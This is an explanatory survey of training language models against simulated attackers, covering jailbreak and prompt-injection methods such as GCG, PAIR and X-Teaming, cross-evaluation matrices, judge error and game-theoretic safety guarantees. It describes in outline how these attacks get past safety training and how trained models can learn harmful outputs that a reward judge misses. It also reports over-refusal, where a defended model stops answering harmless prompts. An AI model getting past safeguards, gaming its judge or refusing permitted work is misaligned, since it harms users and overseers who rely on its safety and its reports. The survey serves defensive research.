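# Do models trained against one simulated attacker resist other attackers and people?

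## Training a model to resist simulated attackers

Developers use safety training to teach language models to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware, and to ignore commands from people who have no authority over them. People keep finding wordings that get around this training. One remedy is to attack the model during training and correct it each time an attack works. Human testers can write the attacks, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use a program instead, usually another language model. This program is called the simulated attacker, and the model or filter being trained is called the defender. Even if a defender learns to resist one simulated attacker, its results against that attacker don't show whether it will resist a different one or a person.

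### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that a model answers it. The attacker might present the request as role play, a hypothetical question, or an instruction that supposedly overrides the model's rules. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes the weakness as a failure of invariance, meaning that the model's answer changes with how the request is presented, even though the intent behind it stays the same.

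A prompt injection targets an application built on a model. The attacker plants instructions that compete with the task the developer gave the model. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect injections. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the application. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides them in material that the application will fetch later, such as a web page, so the victim can be a user who only asked for a summary.

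Both kinds of attack exploit uneven training. A model learns language from an enormous range of text, but its safety training covers far fewer examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses an older term for the result, mismatched generalization. The model understands a request in an unusual form, but its tendency to refuse does not extend to that form. Training against a simulated attacker is meant to close this gap by adding more forms of request to the safety training.

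### The training loop

Each round of training starts with a goal for the attacker, such as getting a useful answer to a harmful request. The attacker writes an attack to achieve that goal, and the defender answers. A judge, which is a model or program, scores the answer on whether the attack succeeded. The training software then adjusts the defender's parameters before the next round.

Developers adjust the defender in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair each attack with the response they want, usually a refusal, and training makes that response more likely. In reinforcement learning, the defender produces its own responses, the judge's score serves as a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Reinforcement learning doesn't require developers to supply the responses, but any errors in the judge's scores affect what the defender learns.

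*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a full example of this training, which starts from 26,000 seed requests, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites each harmful seed into a stealthier version and each harmless seed into one that only looks suspicious. A classifier then labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the defender's response is harmful, and whether that response is a refusal. The defender earns one reward for a harmless response and another for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker receives the same two rewards with the sign reversed.

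In that system the attacker also learns, which is called joint training. Liu and colleagues use self-play, a variant in which one model plays both roles. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, uses two separate models and updates them in turn, freezing one while the other learns. It also trains attackers in conversations of up to five turns, where the attacker reads each reply before writing its next message. An attacker that changes its approach in response to the defender is called an adaptive attacker. A simpler loop keeps the attacker fixed throughout training.

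### Where the training attacks come from

The easiest source of attacks to use is a fixed collection. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) released XGuard-Train, a collection of 30,000 multi-turn jailbreak conversations for safety training. Developers can use such a collection with any model, but the attacks were written in advance and don't change as the defender changes.

A second source of attacks is an existing language model prompted to write them, and perhaps to revise them after a refusal. The wording of its attacks varies even though its parameters stay fixed. Search procedures generate many variants of an attack and keep the ones that bring the defender closer to complying.

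The last source is an attacker trained with a reward for successful attacks. Removing a model's refusals isn't enough to make it a good attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested single-message attacks on GPT-4.1 by versions of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. A version without refusals succeeded on 22.5% of goals, and a version trained to attack succeeded on 79.1%.

These sources overlap in practice. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced the method PAIR, describes it as a prompted attacker that one can also see as a search, and proposes using its output as a dataset for fine-tuning. PAIR is one of 18 methods that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, compared on a common set of harmful behaviors that has since become a standard test. Six methods come up repeatedly in the experiments on transfer:

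| Method | Main source of attacks | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Search | Alters a string of tokens at the end of a request until an agreeable answer becomes more likely |
| AutoDAN | Search | Evolves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm |
| PAIR | Prompted model | Writes a prompt, reads the reply and refines the prompt over repeated tries |
| TAP | Prompted model | Refines prompts along several branches of a tree |
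| PAP | Prompted model | Rephrases a request using strategies of persuasion |
| X-Teaming | Prompted models | Cooperating agents plan a multi-turn conversation, carry it out and adapt it |

### A fixed attacker as part of the training environment

The defender learns only from the attacks it meets in training. A fixed attacker is therefore part of the training environment, like the seed requests and the judge, and the defender adapts to the patterns in its attacks. If every training attack opens with a role-play scene, the defender can score perfectly by refusing role play, without learning which requests are harmful.

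Li and colleagues argue that when a surface feature of a prompt, such as a particular word, carries much more information about the label ("attack" or "benign") than the prompt's intent does, training can minimize error by relying on that feature. This condition is too strong if taken literally, because intent determines the label. The argument only requires a surface feature that predicts the label well and is easier to detect than intent.

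Their experiments show models relying on such features. They tested two defenses against prompt injection, StruQ and SecAlign, which fine-tune a model on examples where the malicious instruction often comes late in the prompt. They then put two harmless exam questions into one prompt. On one test, a Llama 3 model with StruQ training refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the original model. Inserting a single word common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that defended agents also missed real attacks. Attacks in an encoding that removed the telltale words got through 81–86% of the time.

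A defender can also pick up something broader than a few trigger words and still fall short. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 against GCG alone. Because GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one attack, they kept a pool of 180 attacks and went on improving a few of them against the current defender at each step. The individual attacks changed, then, while the method stayed fixed. The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, which starts from the same base model. Attack success rates, explained below, ran as follows:

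| Attack at test time | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Stored human jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

Resistance carried over well to human-written templates and AutoDAN, but barely to the two methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training may need to include several different kinds of attack.

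Results for multi-turn attacks are similarly mixed. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData, a dataset from the makers of an attack called ActorAttack. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 79.0% on the original model to 21.4% on the fine-tuned one. The rate for Crescendo, which steers a conversation gradually toward a harmful topic, fell from 60.0% to 12.0%, but X-Teaming's rose from 85.5% to 91.8%. However, the researchers had chosen X-Teaming's settings by testing them on this same fine-tuned model, which probably inflated its success rate.

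A trained attacker may still use only a few tactics. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks eventually relied on one tactic. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that their attackers settled on a narrow set of framings, and suggest this is one reason their defenders remained weak against an older family of human-written jailbreaks.

### What "unseen" can mean

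Researchers often report that a defender resists unseen attacks, but they use "unseen" for very different tests. In the narrowest test, the attacker is the same and only the requests are new. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* trains on 100 harmful requests rewritten by PAIR and tests on 100 others in the same format. A defender that passes this test can't have just memorized particular requests, but it may have learned PAIR's style.

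A new checkpoint is a copy of the attacker saved at another point in its training. It may have learned different tactics, but it shares its origin and reward with the attacker the defender trained against. A new attack method differs more, as when R2D2 is tested against PAIR. Even a defender that resists two techniques separately may fail when an attacker combines them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* tests this hypothesis.

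Two studies that report results against PAIR may have tested different attackers, because the attacker also depends on which language model writes the prompts. Mazeika and colleagues replaced the closed models that some methods originally used with the open model Mixtral 8x7B, and acknowledge that this can weaken the attacks.

A defender that learned to spot injections in emails might have to work in a new task domain, such as medical records. How it handles harmless inputs there matters as much as how it handles attacks. Li and colleagues found that defended models lost up to 40% of their accuracy on harmless questions about topics absent from the defense data.

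The human jailbreaks in Mazeika and colleagues' comparison are templates that people wrote in advance, and a program inserts each request into them. Nobody read R2D2's replies and then tried a different attack. Good results on these templates are therefore evidence that a model resists replayed human attacks, but only weak evidence that it resists a person who adapts.

A held-out attacker, which the developers use only for testing, may be new in one or more of these senses. The same is true of the attackers in the columns of a cross-evaluation matrix, a table that shows how every defender performs against every attacker.

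### Attack success rate and its judges

The usual score is the attack success rate, or ASR, and a lower value is better for the defender. Mazeika and colleagues define it for N test attacks as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where f(xᵢ) is the defender's response to attack xᵢ, y is the harmful behavior the attacker wants, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A response counts as a success if the model clearly tries to comply, even if, say, its code contains errors. That rule keeps a defender from looking safe merely because it is incompetent.

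One attacker can look stronger than another simply because the experimenters let it try more often. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published success rates usually count goals reached, however many attempts each goal took. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works once in a hundred tries will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison, in which one attack method had 392 responses per goal to choose from and its rival had one. In their own test on Llama 2 7B, the researchers sent harmful requests with no jailbreak, drew 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting, and reached a success rate of 83%.

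The judge is another source of error. Mazeika and colleagues' classifier agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the main judge matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five of its errors overstated the attacker's success. However, *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recent judges produced attack success rates differing by about 30% for the same models, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) finds only moderate correlation between judges' verdicts on individual responses.

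*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the harshest assessment of automated judges. Its researchers collected human labels for 6,642 responses to attacks and found that four common judges did little better than chance on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses. But people labeled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which make up most of a typical test and are easy to judge, so the result describes accuracy on contested cases. Those cases still matter a great deal when an attack makes thousands of attempts, because a single harmless response misjudged as harmful is enough to register a success.

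A judge's errors distort comparisons most when they differ between the models or attackers being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected attack success rate (ASR) as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. In their example, two defenders both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The same can happen between attackers. If GCG's odd strings produce garbled replies that the judge mislabels, and PAIR's fluent prompts do not, part of the measured difference between the two comes from the judge.

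Even with a perfect judge, ASR does not measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A defender that refuses everything has an ASR of zero against every attacker, including those absent from its training, so it appears to generalize perfectly. Liu and colleagues tested a defense called LLM-LAT that nearly eliminated harmful responses from Llama 3.1 8B. But on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the share the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

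Developers also train the defender on harmless requests so that it doesn't learn to refuse them. Liu and colleagues' loop includes harmless requests that look suspicious, and the defender loses reward whenever it refuses one. Bullwinkel and colleagues mix ordinary requests into each batch and reward useful answers to them. Their defender with the lowest attack success rates still answered 93.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 95.6% for the original model.

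## Building and reading a cross-evaluation matrix

An attack success rate describes one defender facing one attacker. Testing whether resistance carries over to other attackers requires measuring every pairing of several defenders and several attackers in the same way. A cross-evaluation matrix shows the results, with one row per defender and one column per attacker.

### What a cell measures

The cell in row i and column j, written M(i, j), is the expected result of defender i against attacker j on a shared set of test goals:

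M(i, j) = E[s(g, r)].

Here g is a goal drawn at random, r is the defender's response when attacker j pursues that goal, and s is 1 if the response counts as a successful attack and 0 otherwise. The expectation averages over the goals and the randomness in both models. Experimenters can't observe this value directly, so they estimate it with the ASR measured over a limited number of attacks.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. Those quantities depend on the criterion for success, the distribution of goals and the conditions of the attack, such as how many attempts the attacker gets. In a matrix, all of these should stay the same across cells, so that only the defender and the attacker vary.

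The goals also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected ten published test prompts about political activities and found that only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A defender that sensibly answers such prompts gets a higher ASR in every column.

If the defender in row i trained against the attacker in column i, the diagonal cells hold the matched pairings and the other cells hold the unmatched ones. The transfer gap is the difference between the matched and unmatched results. Published tables don't always use this order. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, puts the attacker first, so its M(i, j) is attacker i against guardrail j.

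### Running the experiment

The cleanest design trains identical copies of one model, each against a different attacker, and keeps the training requests, judge, algorithm and share of harmless requests the same. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used this design to train copies of one assistant against different user simulators, which are language models that play ordinary users instead of attackers. They kept the scoring rubric and judges constant. Any difference between the trained assistants then comes from the simulator or from chance.

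Holding all else equal is harder with attackers, because GCG takes far longer to produce an attack than a prompted model does. Experimenters can therefore give each defender the same number of attacks or the same computing time, but not both.

Attackers also differ in how much a defender can learn from them. In some forms of reinforcement learning, including the one Bullwinkel and colleagues use, the defender learns from differences in reward among several responses to the same goal. If a weak attacker almost never succeeds, the responses all earn nearly the same reward and the defender learns little. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominated when both models started from scratch, so they trained the attacker alone first. A defender may therefore get poor results because the attacker it trained against was weak, rather than because that attacker's methods were unusual.

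After training, the experimenters freeze all the models and run every attacker against every defender, preferably on goals that were not used to train any defender. Man and colleagues built their matrix from the same 65 scenarios they used for training, so they treat it as a description of how training went and measure performance on new cases with separate benchmarks.

Experimenters have to run an adaptive attacker separately against each defender. If they record its attacks on one defender and replay them on the others, the attacker can adjust only to the first, so the cells in that attacker's column no longer measure the same thing.

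The matrix also needs a row for the starting model, before any training against attackers. This baseline shows how strong each attacker is. An ASR of 10% is a poor result for a defender if the same attacker had an ASR of only 12% against the starting model.

The smallest useful matrix has four cells. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender through self-play, includes one that crosses the trained and untrained versions of each. A falling attack success rate during joint training can mean that the defender improved or that the attacker got worse. Testing each trained model against its untrained opponent separates the two explanations. But with only one trained defender, such a matrix can't show whether training against a different attacker would have worked better.

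### Columns for harmless requests and people

Another column records how defenders handle harmless requests, because ASR doesn't measure over-refusal. For this reason, Man and colleagues score their guardrails on harmless tasks separately from the matrix.

The harmless column needs a quality score as well as a refusal rate, because a model's answers can get worse even when it refuses nothing. The defender in *CHASE* (2026) refused none of 100 ordinary harmless prompts, yet its score on MT-Bench, which rates answer quality out of 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. The column should also include harmless requests that look suspicious, because ordinary ones may be too easy to reveal over-refusal.

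Experimenters can also add columns for held-out attackers, where every result is unmatched. The most informative held-out attackers are people, who can change tactics in ways that a program may not. To make the human column fair, experimenters would assign people to defenders at random, hide which defender they face and give everyone the same amount of time. If everyone attacked the defenders in the same order, the later ones would face more practiced attackers.

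Testing with people is expensive, so the human columns of a matrix are often incomplete. Suh and colleagues trained four assistants in their main comparison but tested only two of them, along with the starting model, in a study with 283 people. Participants chose between two assistants' responses at each turn. Their choices rank the assistants but don't provide scores on the same scale as the rest of the matrix.

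### Joint policy correlation

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar matrix to measure how much agents overfit to the partners they learn with. The researchers trained a pair of agents in each of several runs, changing only the random seed between runs. They used independent reinforcement learning, in which each agent treats the other agents as part of its environment. They then paired player 1 from every run with player 2 from every run and averaged the two players' combined reward over 100 episodes.

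They called the result a joint policy correlation matrix. Its diagonal shows how agents perform with the partner they learned with, and its other cells show how they perform with a partner from another run. The average proportional loss summarizes the difference:

R₋ = (D − O) / D,

where D is the mean reward on the diagonal and O is the mean reward off it. A value of 0 means that agents do equally well with either kind of partner. A value of 0.5 means that they lose half their reward with an unfamiliar one.

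The agents moved around grid-shaped maps and could see only the area near them. In laser tag, they scored by hitting each other with a beam of light. In gathering, they collected apples. In pathfind, each agent earned a point once both had reached their destinations.

| Game and map | D | O | Proportional loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 0.342 |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 0.625 |
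| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 0.717 |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.003 |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 0.022 |

In laser tag, agents lost between a third and nearly three quarters of their reward when paired with an unfamiliar partner. The loss grew with the size of the map, as the agents saw a smaller part of it. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the other two games showed almost no loss because the agents in them didn't need to coordinate. Overfitting to a partner therefore depends on the task as well as the training method.

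The unfamiliar partners in this experiment had the same training, rewards and game, and differed only in their random seed. For a defender, the equivalent would be an attacker from a new run of the same attack method, which is one of the smallest differences an unseen attacker can have. Experimenters can use this as a control in a cross-evaluation matrix by training two defenders against separate runs of one attack method and then swapping the attackers. If each defender fails against the other's attacker, it has overfitted to a particular run, and that is enough to explain its failures against other methods.

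The measure needs two changes before it can describe attackers and defenders. First, adding the two players' rewards makes no sense when one player's gain is the other's loss, because the total never changes. Lanctot and colleagues calculate a separate loss for each player in games where the players have different roles, and here the defender's loss is the one that matters. Second, the formula requires a score for which higher is better, such as defense success (100% minus ASR).

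The same paper proposes a remedy for overfitting, policy-space response oracles, which trains each agent against a mixture of opponents.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Each of the three defenders trained against the attacker with the same letter. The table gives ASR in percent, with matched pairings in bold.

| Defender | Attacker A | Attacker B | Attacker C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
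| Defender A | **8** | 42 | 35 |
| Defender B | 38 | **10** | 30 |
| Defender C | 20 | 24 | **12** |
| Untrained | 60 | 64 | 58 |

The diagonal mean is (8 + 10 + 12) / 3 = 10%. The off-diagonal mean, which leaves out the untrained row, is (42 + 35 + 38 + 30 + 20 + 24) / 6 = 31.5%. The transfer gap is therefore 21.5 percentage points.

The proportional loss uses mean defense success, which is 90% against matched attackers and 68.5% against unmatched ones. The loss is (90 − 68.5) / 90, or about 0.24. The change looks larger in terms of attack success, which more than triples from 10% to 31.5%. Both descriptions are correct, so a reader needs to know which scale a summary uses.

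The proportional loss also does not account for how well the model resisted attacks before training. The untrained model has a mean ASR of 60.7%, so it stops 39.3% of attacks. Even if training had no effect on unmatched attackers, the loss would be (90 − 39.3) / 90, or 0.56, rather than 1.

A more direct summary is the share of the improvement that transfers. Training lowers ASR by 60.7 − 10 = 50.7 points in matched pairings and by 60.7 − 31.5 = 29.2 points in unmatched ones, so the share that transfers is 29.2 / 50.7, or about 58%. This ratio is useful only when the matched improvement is large, because if training barely helped against the attacker used in training, small measurement errors could produce almost any percentage.

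The defenders differ widely, which the average doesn't show. Defender C, for example, improves on the untrained model by 46 points against the attacker it was trained against and by 40 points against each of the others, so it keeps 87% (40/46) of its improvement.

| Defender | Matched ASR | Mean unmatched ASR | Share of improvement that transfers | Worst case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 8% | 38.5% | 43% | 42%, against attacker B |
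| B | 10% | 34% | 46% | 38%, against attacker A |
| C | 12% | 22% | 87% | 24%, against attacker B |

Defender C has the highest ASR against its own training attacker but the lowest worst-case ASR. A developer who tested each defender only against its own training attacker would choose defender A, which has the highest worst-case ASR of the three. The worst case is the better guide when attackers can try several methods and keep the one that works. The row mean is more suitable when the mix of attacks is known and stable, if the developer weights each column by how common that attack is. Neither number covers attackers that are missing from the matrix.

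### Compare defenders within a column

Defender A has an ASR of 42% against attacker B and 35% against attacker C. Most of this gap existed before training, because C is also the weaker attacker against the untrained model. Compared with that baseline, training reduced ASR by practically the same amount against both attackers, 22 points for B and 23 points for C.

Within a column, the attacker stays the same, so differences between cells reflect the defenders. Against attacker A, the rate is 60% for the untrained model, 38% for defender B, 20% for defender C and 8% for defender A. Suh and colleagues likewise advise comparing their scores only when the simulator is the same, because cooperative simulated users raise every assistant's score.

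### Chance differences between runs and goals

Two defenders trained against the same attacker can differ because of the random seed. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each version of their system three times and tested it on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. The full version had a mean ASR of 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points across runs. The version whose attacker had no training beforehand had a mean of 32.1% and a standard deviation of 16.9 points. The means differ by about 10 points, but the standard error of that difference is also about 10 points. A single run of each version could easily have reversed their order.

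A matrix with one run per row has the same weakness. Testing on more goals doesn't fix it, because that only measures the same run more precisely. Cost is the usual obstacle to training more runs, and Man and colleagues give it as their reason for training each version of their guardrail only once.

The number of goals matters too. If each cell in the invented matrix came from 100 independent goals, the 4-point difference between defenders A and C on the diagonal would have a standard error of about 4 points, so their order there could be chance. The 14-point difference between the worst cases of defenders B and C would be about twice its standard error, which is stronger but not overwhelming evidence of a real difference. In Man and colleagues' matrix, each cell covers 65 scenarios, so one scenario moves a cell by about 1.5 points.

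The usual error bars can make small tests look more precise than they are. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that methods based on the central limit theorem usually understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. For a cell with no successful attacks in 50 attempts, the standard formula gives an error bar of zero width, yet a defender with a true ASR of almost 6% would produce that result about one time in 20.

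Related goals add less information than independent ones. If a test contains ten rewordings of each request, a defender that resists one will probably resist several others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends grouping related questions when calculating standard errors, and notes that doing so can more than triple the errors.

Noise also affects which defender looks best. The highest cell in a row is high partly by chance, so measured worst cases tend to be too high, especially in matrices with many columns. The row that looks best out of many also owes part of its result to luck, so a developer who uses a matrix to choose a defender should test the chosen one again on new goals.

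### Unequal attempts

Every column needs the same number of attempts per goal, because extra attempts raise an attacker's ASR. In the invented matrix, ten independent attempts instead of one could raise attacker A's ASR against defender A from 8% to 57%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because some goals are much harder than others.

Giving attackers unequal numbers of attempts can create or hide a transfer gap. Transfer looks worse when the unmatched cells get extra attempts and better when the matched cells do. The problem is easy to miss with methods such as PAIR, which make several attempts by design and stop when one succeeds. Experimenters can report the ASR after one attempt, after ten and so on, so that readers can compare attackers at the same number of attempts.

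### A judge shared by training and testing

If the same judge provides the training reward and scores the matrix entries, a defender can learn to score well by producing harmful responses that the judge misses. This could lower the measured attack success rate against every attacker, which would look like resistance that transfers.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied this risk with Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. On one set of 267 harmful responses, Jev rated 30 as safe with high confidence. The researchers then trained models with Jev's verdicts as the reward and used a different judge to look for harm that Jev had missed. When the reward was the probability itself, the amount of missed harm fell in all 11 runs, but in most of them it made up a growing share of the remaining harm. When the reward was reduced to pass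 or fail, the amount of missed harm rose in both runs. The form of the reward can therefore determine whether training removes harmful responses or shifts them toward ones the judge misses.

One precaution is to use different judges for training and testing, as Suh and colleagues do. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also keeps its evaluation judge out of training. This helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed, one other safety classifier also missed 15 and another missed 16. If the judges' errors were independent, the first classifier would have missed about three. Lee and colleagues also found ten responses that Jev had confidently passed but people labeled harmful. None of the language models they tried as judges caught more than one of the ten.

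The judge can also bias the matrix in an attacker's favor. Some search methods use a judge's score to improve their attacks, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that they may find prompts whose outputs the judge wrongly scores as harmful. If the same judge is used to fill in the matrix, the scores throughout that attacker's column will be too high.

Human labels are the best check on the judge, and every cell needs them because the judge's accuracy varies with both the attacker and the defender. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected at least 105 human labels for each of its 20 combinations of attack and model. It recommends multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses people confirm as harmful. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful responses the judge missed. Finding those requires people to read some of the responses the judge passed.

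### Over-refusal across a whole row

Over-refusal lowers the ASR across a whole row of the matrix. If the untrained model from the invented example refused 60% of all requests at random, its ASR would fall from 60%, 64% and 58% to about 24%, 26% and 23%. Its worst case would then be lower than those of defenders A and B, and almost as low as defender C's, even though the model had learned nothing about attacks.

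The attack matrix alone can't rule out that defender C got its results by refusing requests regardless of their content. Adding a column of harmless requests would test this, because a model that refuses 60% of requests at random would also refuse 60% of the harmless ones.

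## What game theory guarantees against attackers not seen in training

A cross-evaluation matrix can include only attackers that someone has built, but game theory offers a way to reason about the rest. If an attacker and a defender train against each other until neither can improve, the defender should also be safe against attackers that took no part in the training. Liu and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind to motivate their self-play method. The theorem depends on assumptions that language model training doesn't clearly meet. The training of Go programs comes closer to meeting them, but newly trained attackers have still beaten those programs.

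### The game and the theorem

In the game, an attacker A sends a prompt x, and a defender D reads it and gives a response y. A judge assigns a reward R(x, y) between −1 and 1. An unsafe response earns −1 and a safe one earns at least 0, with more for a useful answer. A plain refusal earns exactly 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. The defender's average reward is

V(A, D) = E[R(x, y)].

The defender tries to raise V and the attacker tries to lower it. One player's gain is always the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. A pair of strategies (A\*, D\*) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy:

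V(A\*, D) ≤ V(A\*, D\*) ≤ V(A, D\*) for every A and D.

The theorem is that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt, including prompts that A\* never sends. The proof takes three steps:

1. A defender that refuses everything earns 0 against any attacker. D\* does at least as well against A\*, so V(A\*, D\*) is at least 0.
2. Suppose D\* gave an unsafe response to some prompt x₀. An attacker that always sent x₀ would hold the defender's reward to −1.
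3. Since −1 is less than 0, the attacker would gain by switching from A\* to x₀. At an equilibrium no switch helps, so x₀ can't exist.

This result covers unseen attackers because the right-hand inequality holds for every attacker A. But the theorem mostly restates the definition of an equilibrium. To confirm that two trained models are at equilibrium, a developer would have to show that no better attacker exists, which is what the developer wanted to know.

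The proof also treats the defender's response to a prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually sample their responses. With sampling, the same argument limits only the average reward for each prompt. If half the responses to x₀ were unsafe and half were safe and earned 1, the average would be 0, and the attacker might have no reason to switch. This can happen on prompts that A\* never sends, which an unseen attacker might use, but not on prompts that A\* sends regularly, because there the defender would gain by dropping the unsafe responses.

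### Testing the assumptions

Liu and colleagues say the theorem describes an equilibrium, and they do not promise that training will reach one. They note that the defender's rate of harmless responses levels off near 100% during training, but that rate is measured against its current training partner. PAIR still succeeded on 10.8% of goals against their trained 14-billion-parameter model, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions failed in practice.

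Getting close to an equilibrium would still limit how often attacks succeed. Suppose neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. The defender could then earn up to ε less than it would by refusing everything, and a different attacker could lower the defender's reward by up to another ε, so the average reward on any prompt is at least −2ε. For a harmful request that the defender can safely answer only by refusing, the probability of a harmful response is therefore at most 2ε, or 2% if ε is 0.01. At that limit, an attacker who sent the prompt 100 times, with independent results, would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Calculating ε for a language model requires knowing how well the best possible attacker would do.

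The proof also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt. If it can produce only the prompts in some set S, the same three steps prove safety only for prompts in S. In Liu and colleagues' game, the attacker sends only one message, so the game doesn't cover conversations of several turns. Even within S, an attacker that never tries a prompt during training can't learn that the prompt works.

The theorem defines a safe response as one that the judge scores at 0 or above. If the judge misses some kind of harm, a defender can be at equilibrium and still produce it. Training won't correct this, because the attacker gets no reward for eliciting harm that the judge misses.

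The assumption that refusals earn zero doesn't match the rewards that Liu and colleagues use in training. Call their reward for a harmless response h and their reward for refusing or answering as appropriate f. The defender loses the same amounts when it does the opposite. The totals are as follows:

| Defender's response | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusal | h + f | h − f |
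| Harmless answer | h − f | h + f |
| Harmful answer | −h − f | −h + f |

If h and f are equal, a harmful answer to a request that the judge labels harmless earns 0, the same as needlessly refusing the request. A reward of 0 therefore doesn't prove safety, and the original argument fails.

A different argument works and has a stronger conclusion. The defender can earn the maximum, h + f, on every prompt by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones safely. This guarantees it h + f against any attacker, so it must earn that much at equilibrium. If some prompt had even a small chance of drawing a worse response, the defender's average reward on that prompt would be below h + f, and the attacker would switch to it. At equilibrium, then, the defender never gives a harmful response or refuses a harmless request, as far as the judge can tell. This argument also removes the problem with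 sampled responses.

Training also rewards both players for following a set output format, and rewards the attacker for keeping the intent of the request it rewrites. One player's gain from these rewards isn't the other's loss, so the full game isn't zero-sum. An attacker might avoid a prompt that would succeed because writing it would reduce its format and intent rewards too much.

Liu and colleagues answer this in an appendix by treating the extra rewards as constraints. The attacker must follow the format and remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must follow the format and not refuse harmless requests. Within those limits the contest over safety is still zero-sum, and they conclude that the theorem applies unchanged. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the constraints forbid. They may also forbid an attacker that sends only x₀. The proof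 can instead use a defender that refuses only harmful requests and an attacker that sends x₀ in place of its other harmful prompts. However, the result then covers only attackers that obey the constraints, which a hostile person has no reason to do.

The training software also enforces these constraints only through penalties. Liu and colleagues point out that the solution approaches the constrained equilibrium as the penalties grow, and that the error is bounded when the penalties are large enough. They don't give a figure for the error in their own settings.

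### Cycling, and how to avoid it

Training against only the latest opponent may never approach an equilibrium, as rock-paper-scissors shows. The best response to rock is paper, to paper is scissors, and to scissors is rock. Each new player always beats the previous one, but three rounds of training lead back to the first player. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each move equally likely.

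A defender could cycle in the same way. It might learn to resist role play, then lose that resistance while learning to handle encoded requests. The attacker would then return to role play. The defender's results against the latest attacker would look excellent in every round.

The double oracle algorithm, the starting point for Lanctot and colleagues, avoids this by keeping every past strategy. It begins with a small set of strategies for each player and finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those sets. Each player then searches all the strategies in the full game for its best response to the other's equilibrium strategy, and adds that response to its set. The process repeats until neither player can find an improvement.

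Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock. Each adds paper, the best response to rock. With just rock and paper, both play paper at equilibrium, so each adds scissors. With all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. No response beats that mixture, so the algorithm stops.

Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player game with a finite number of strategies. In the worst case, as here, it has to add every strategy first, which is manageable with three moves but not with all the prompts someone could write.

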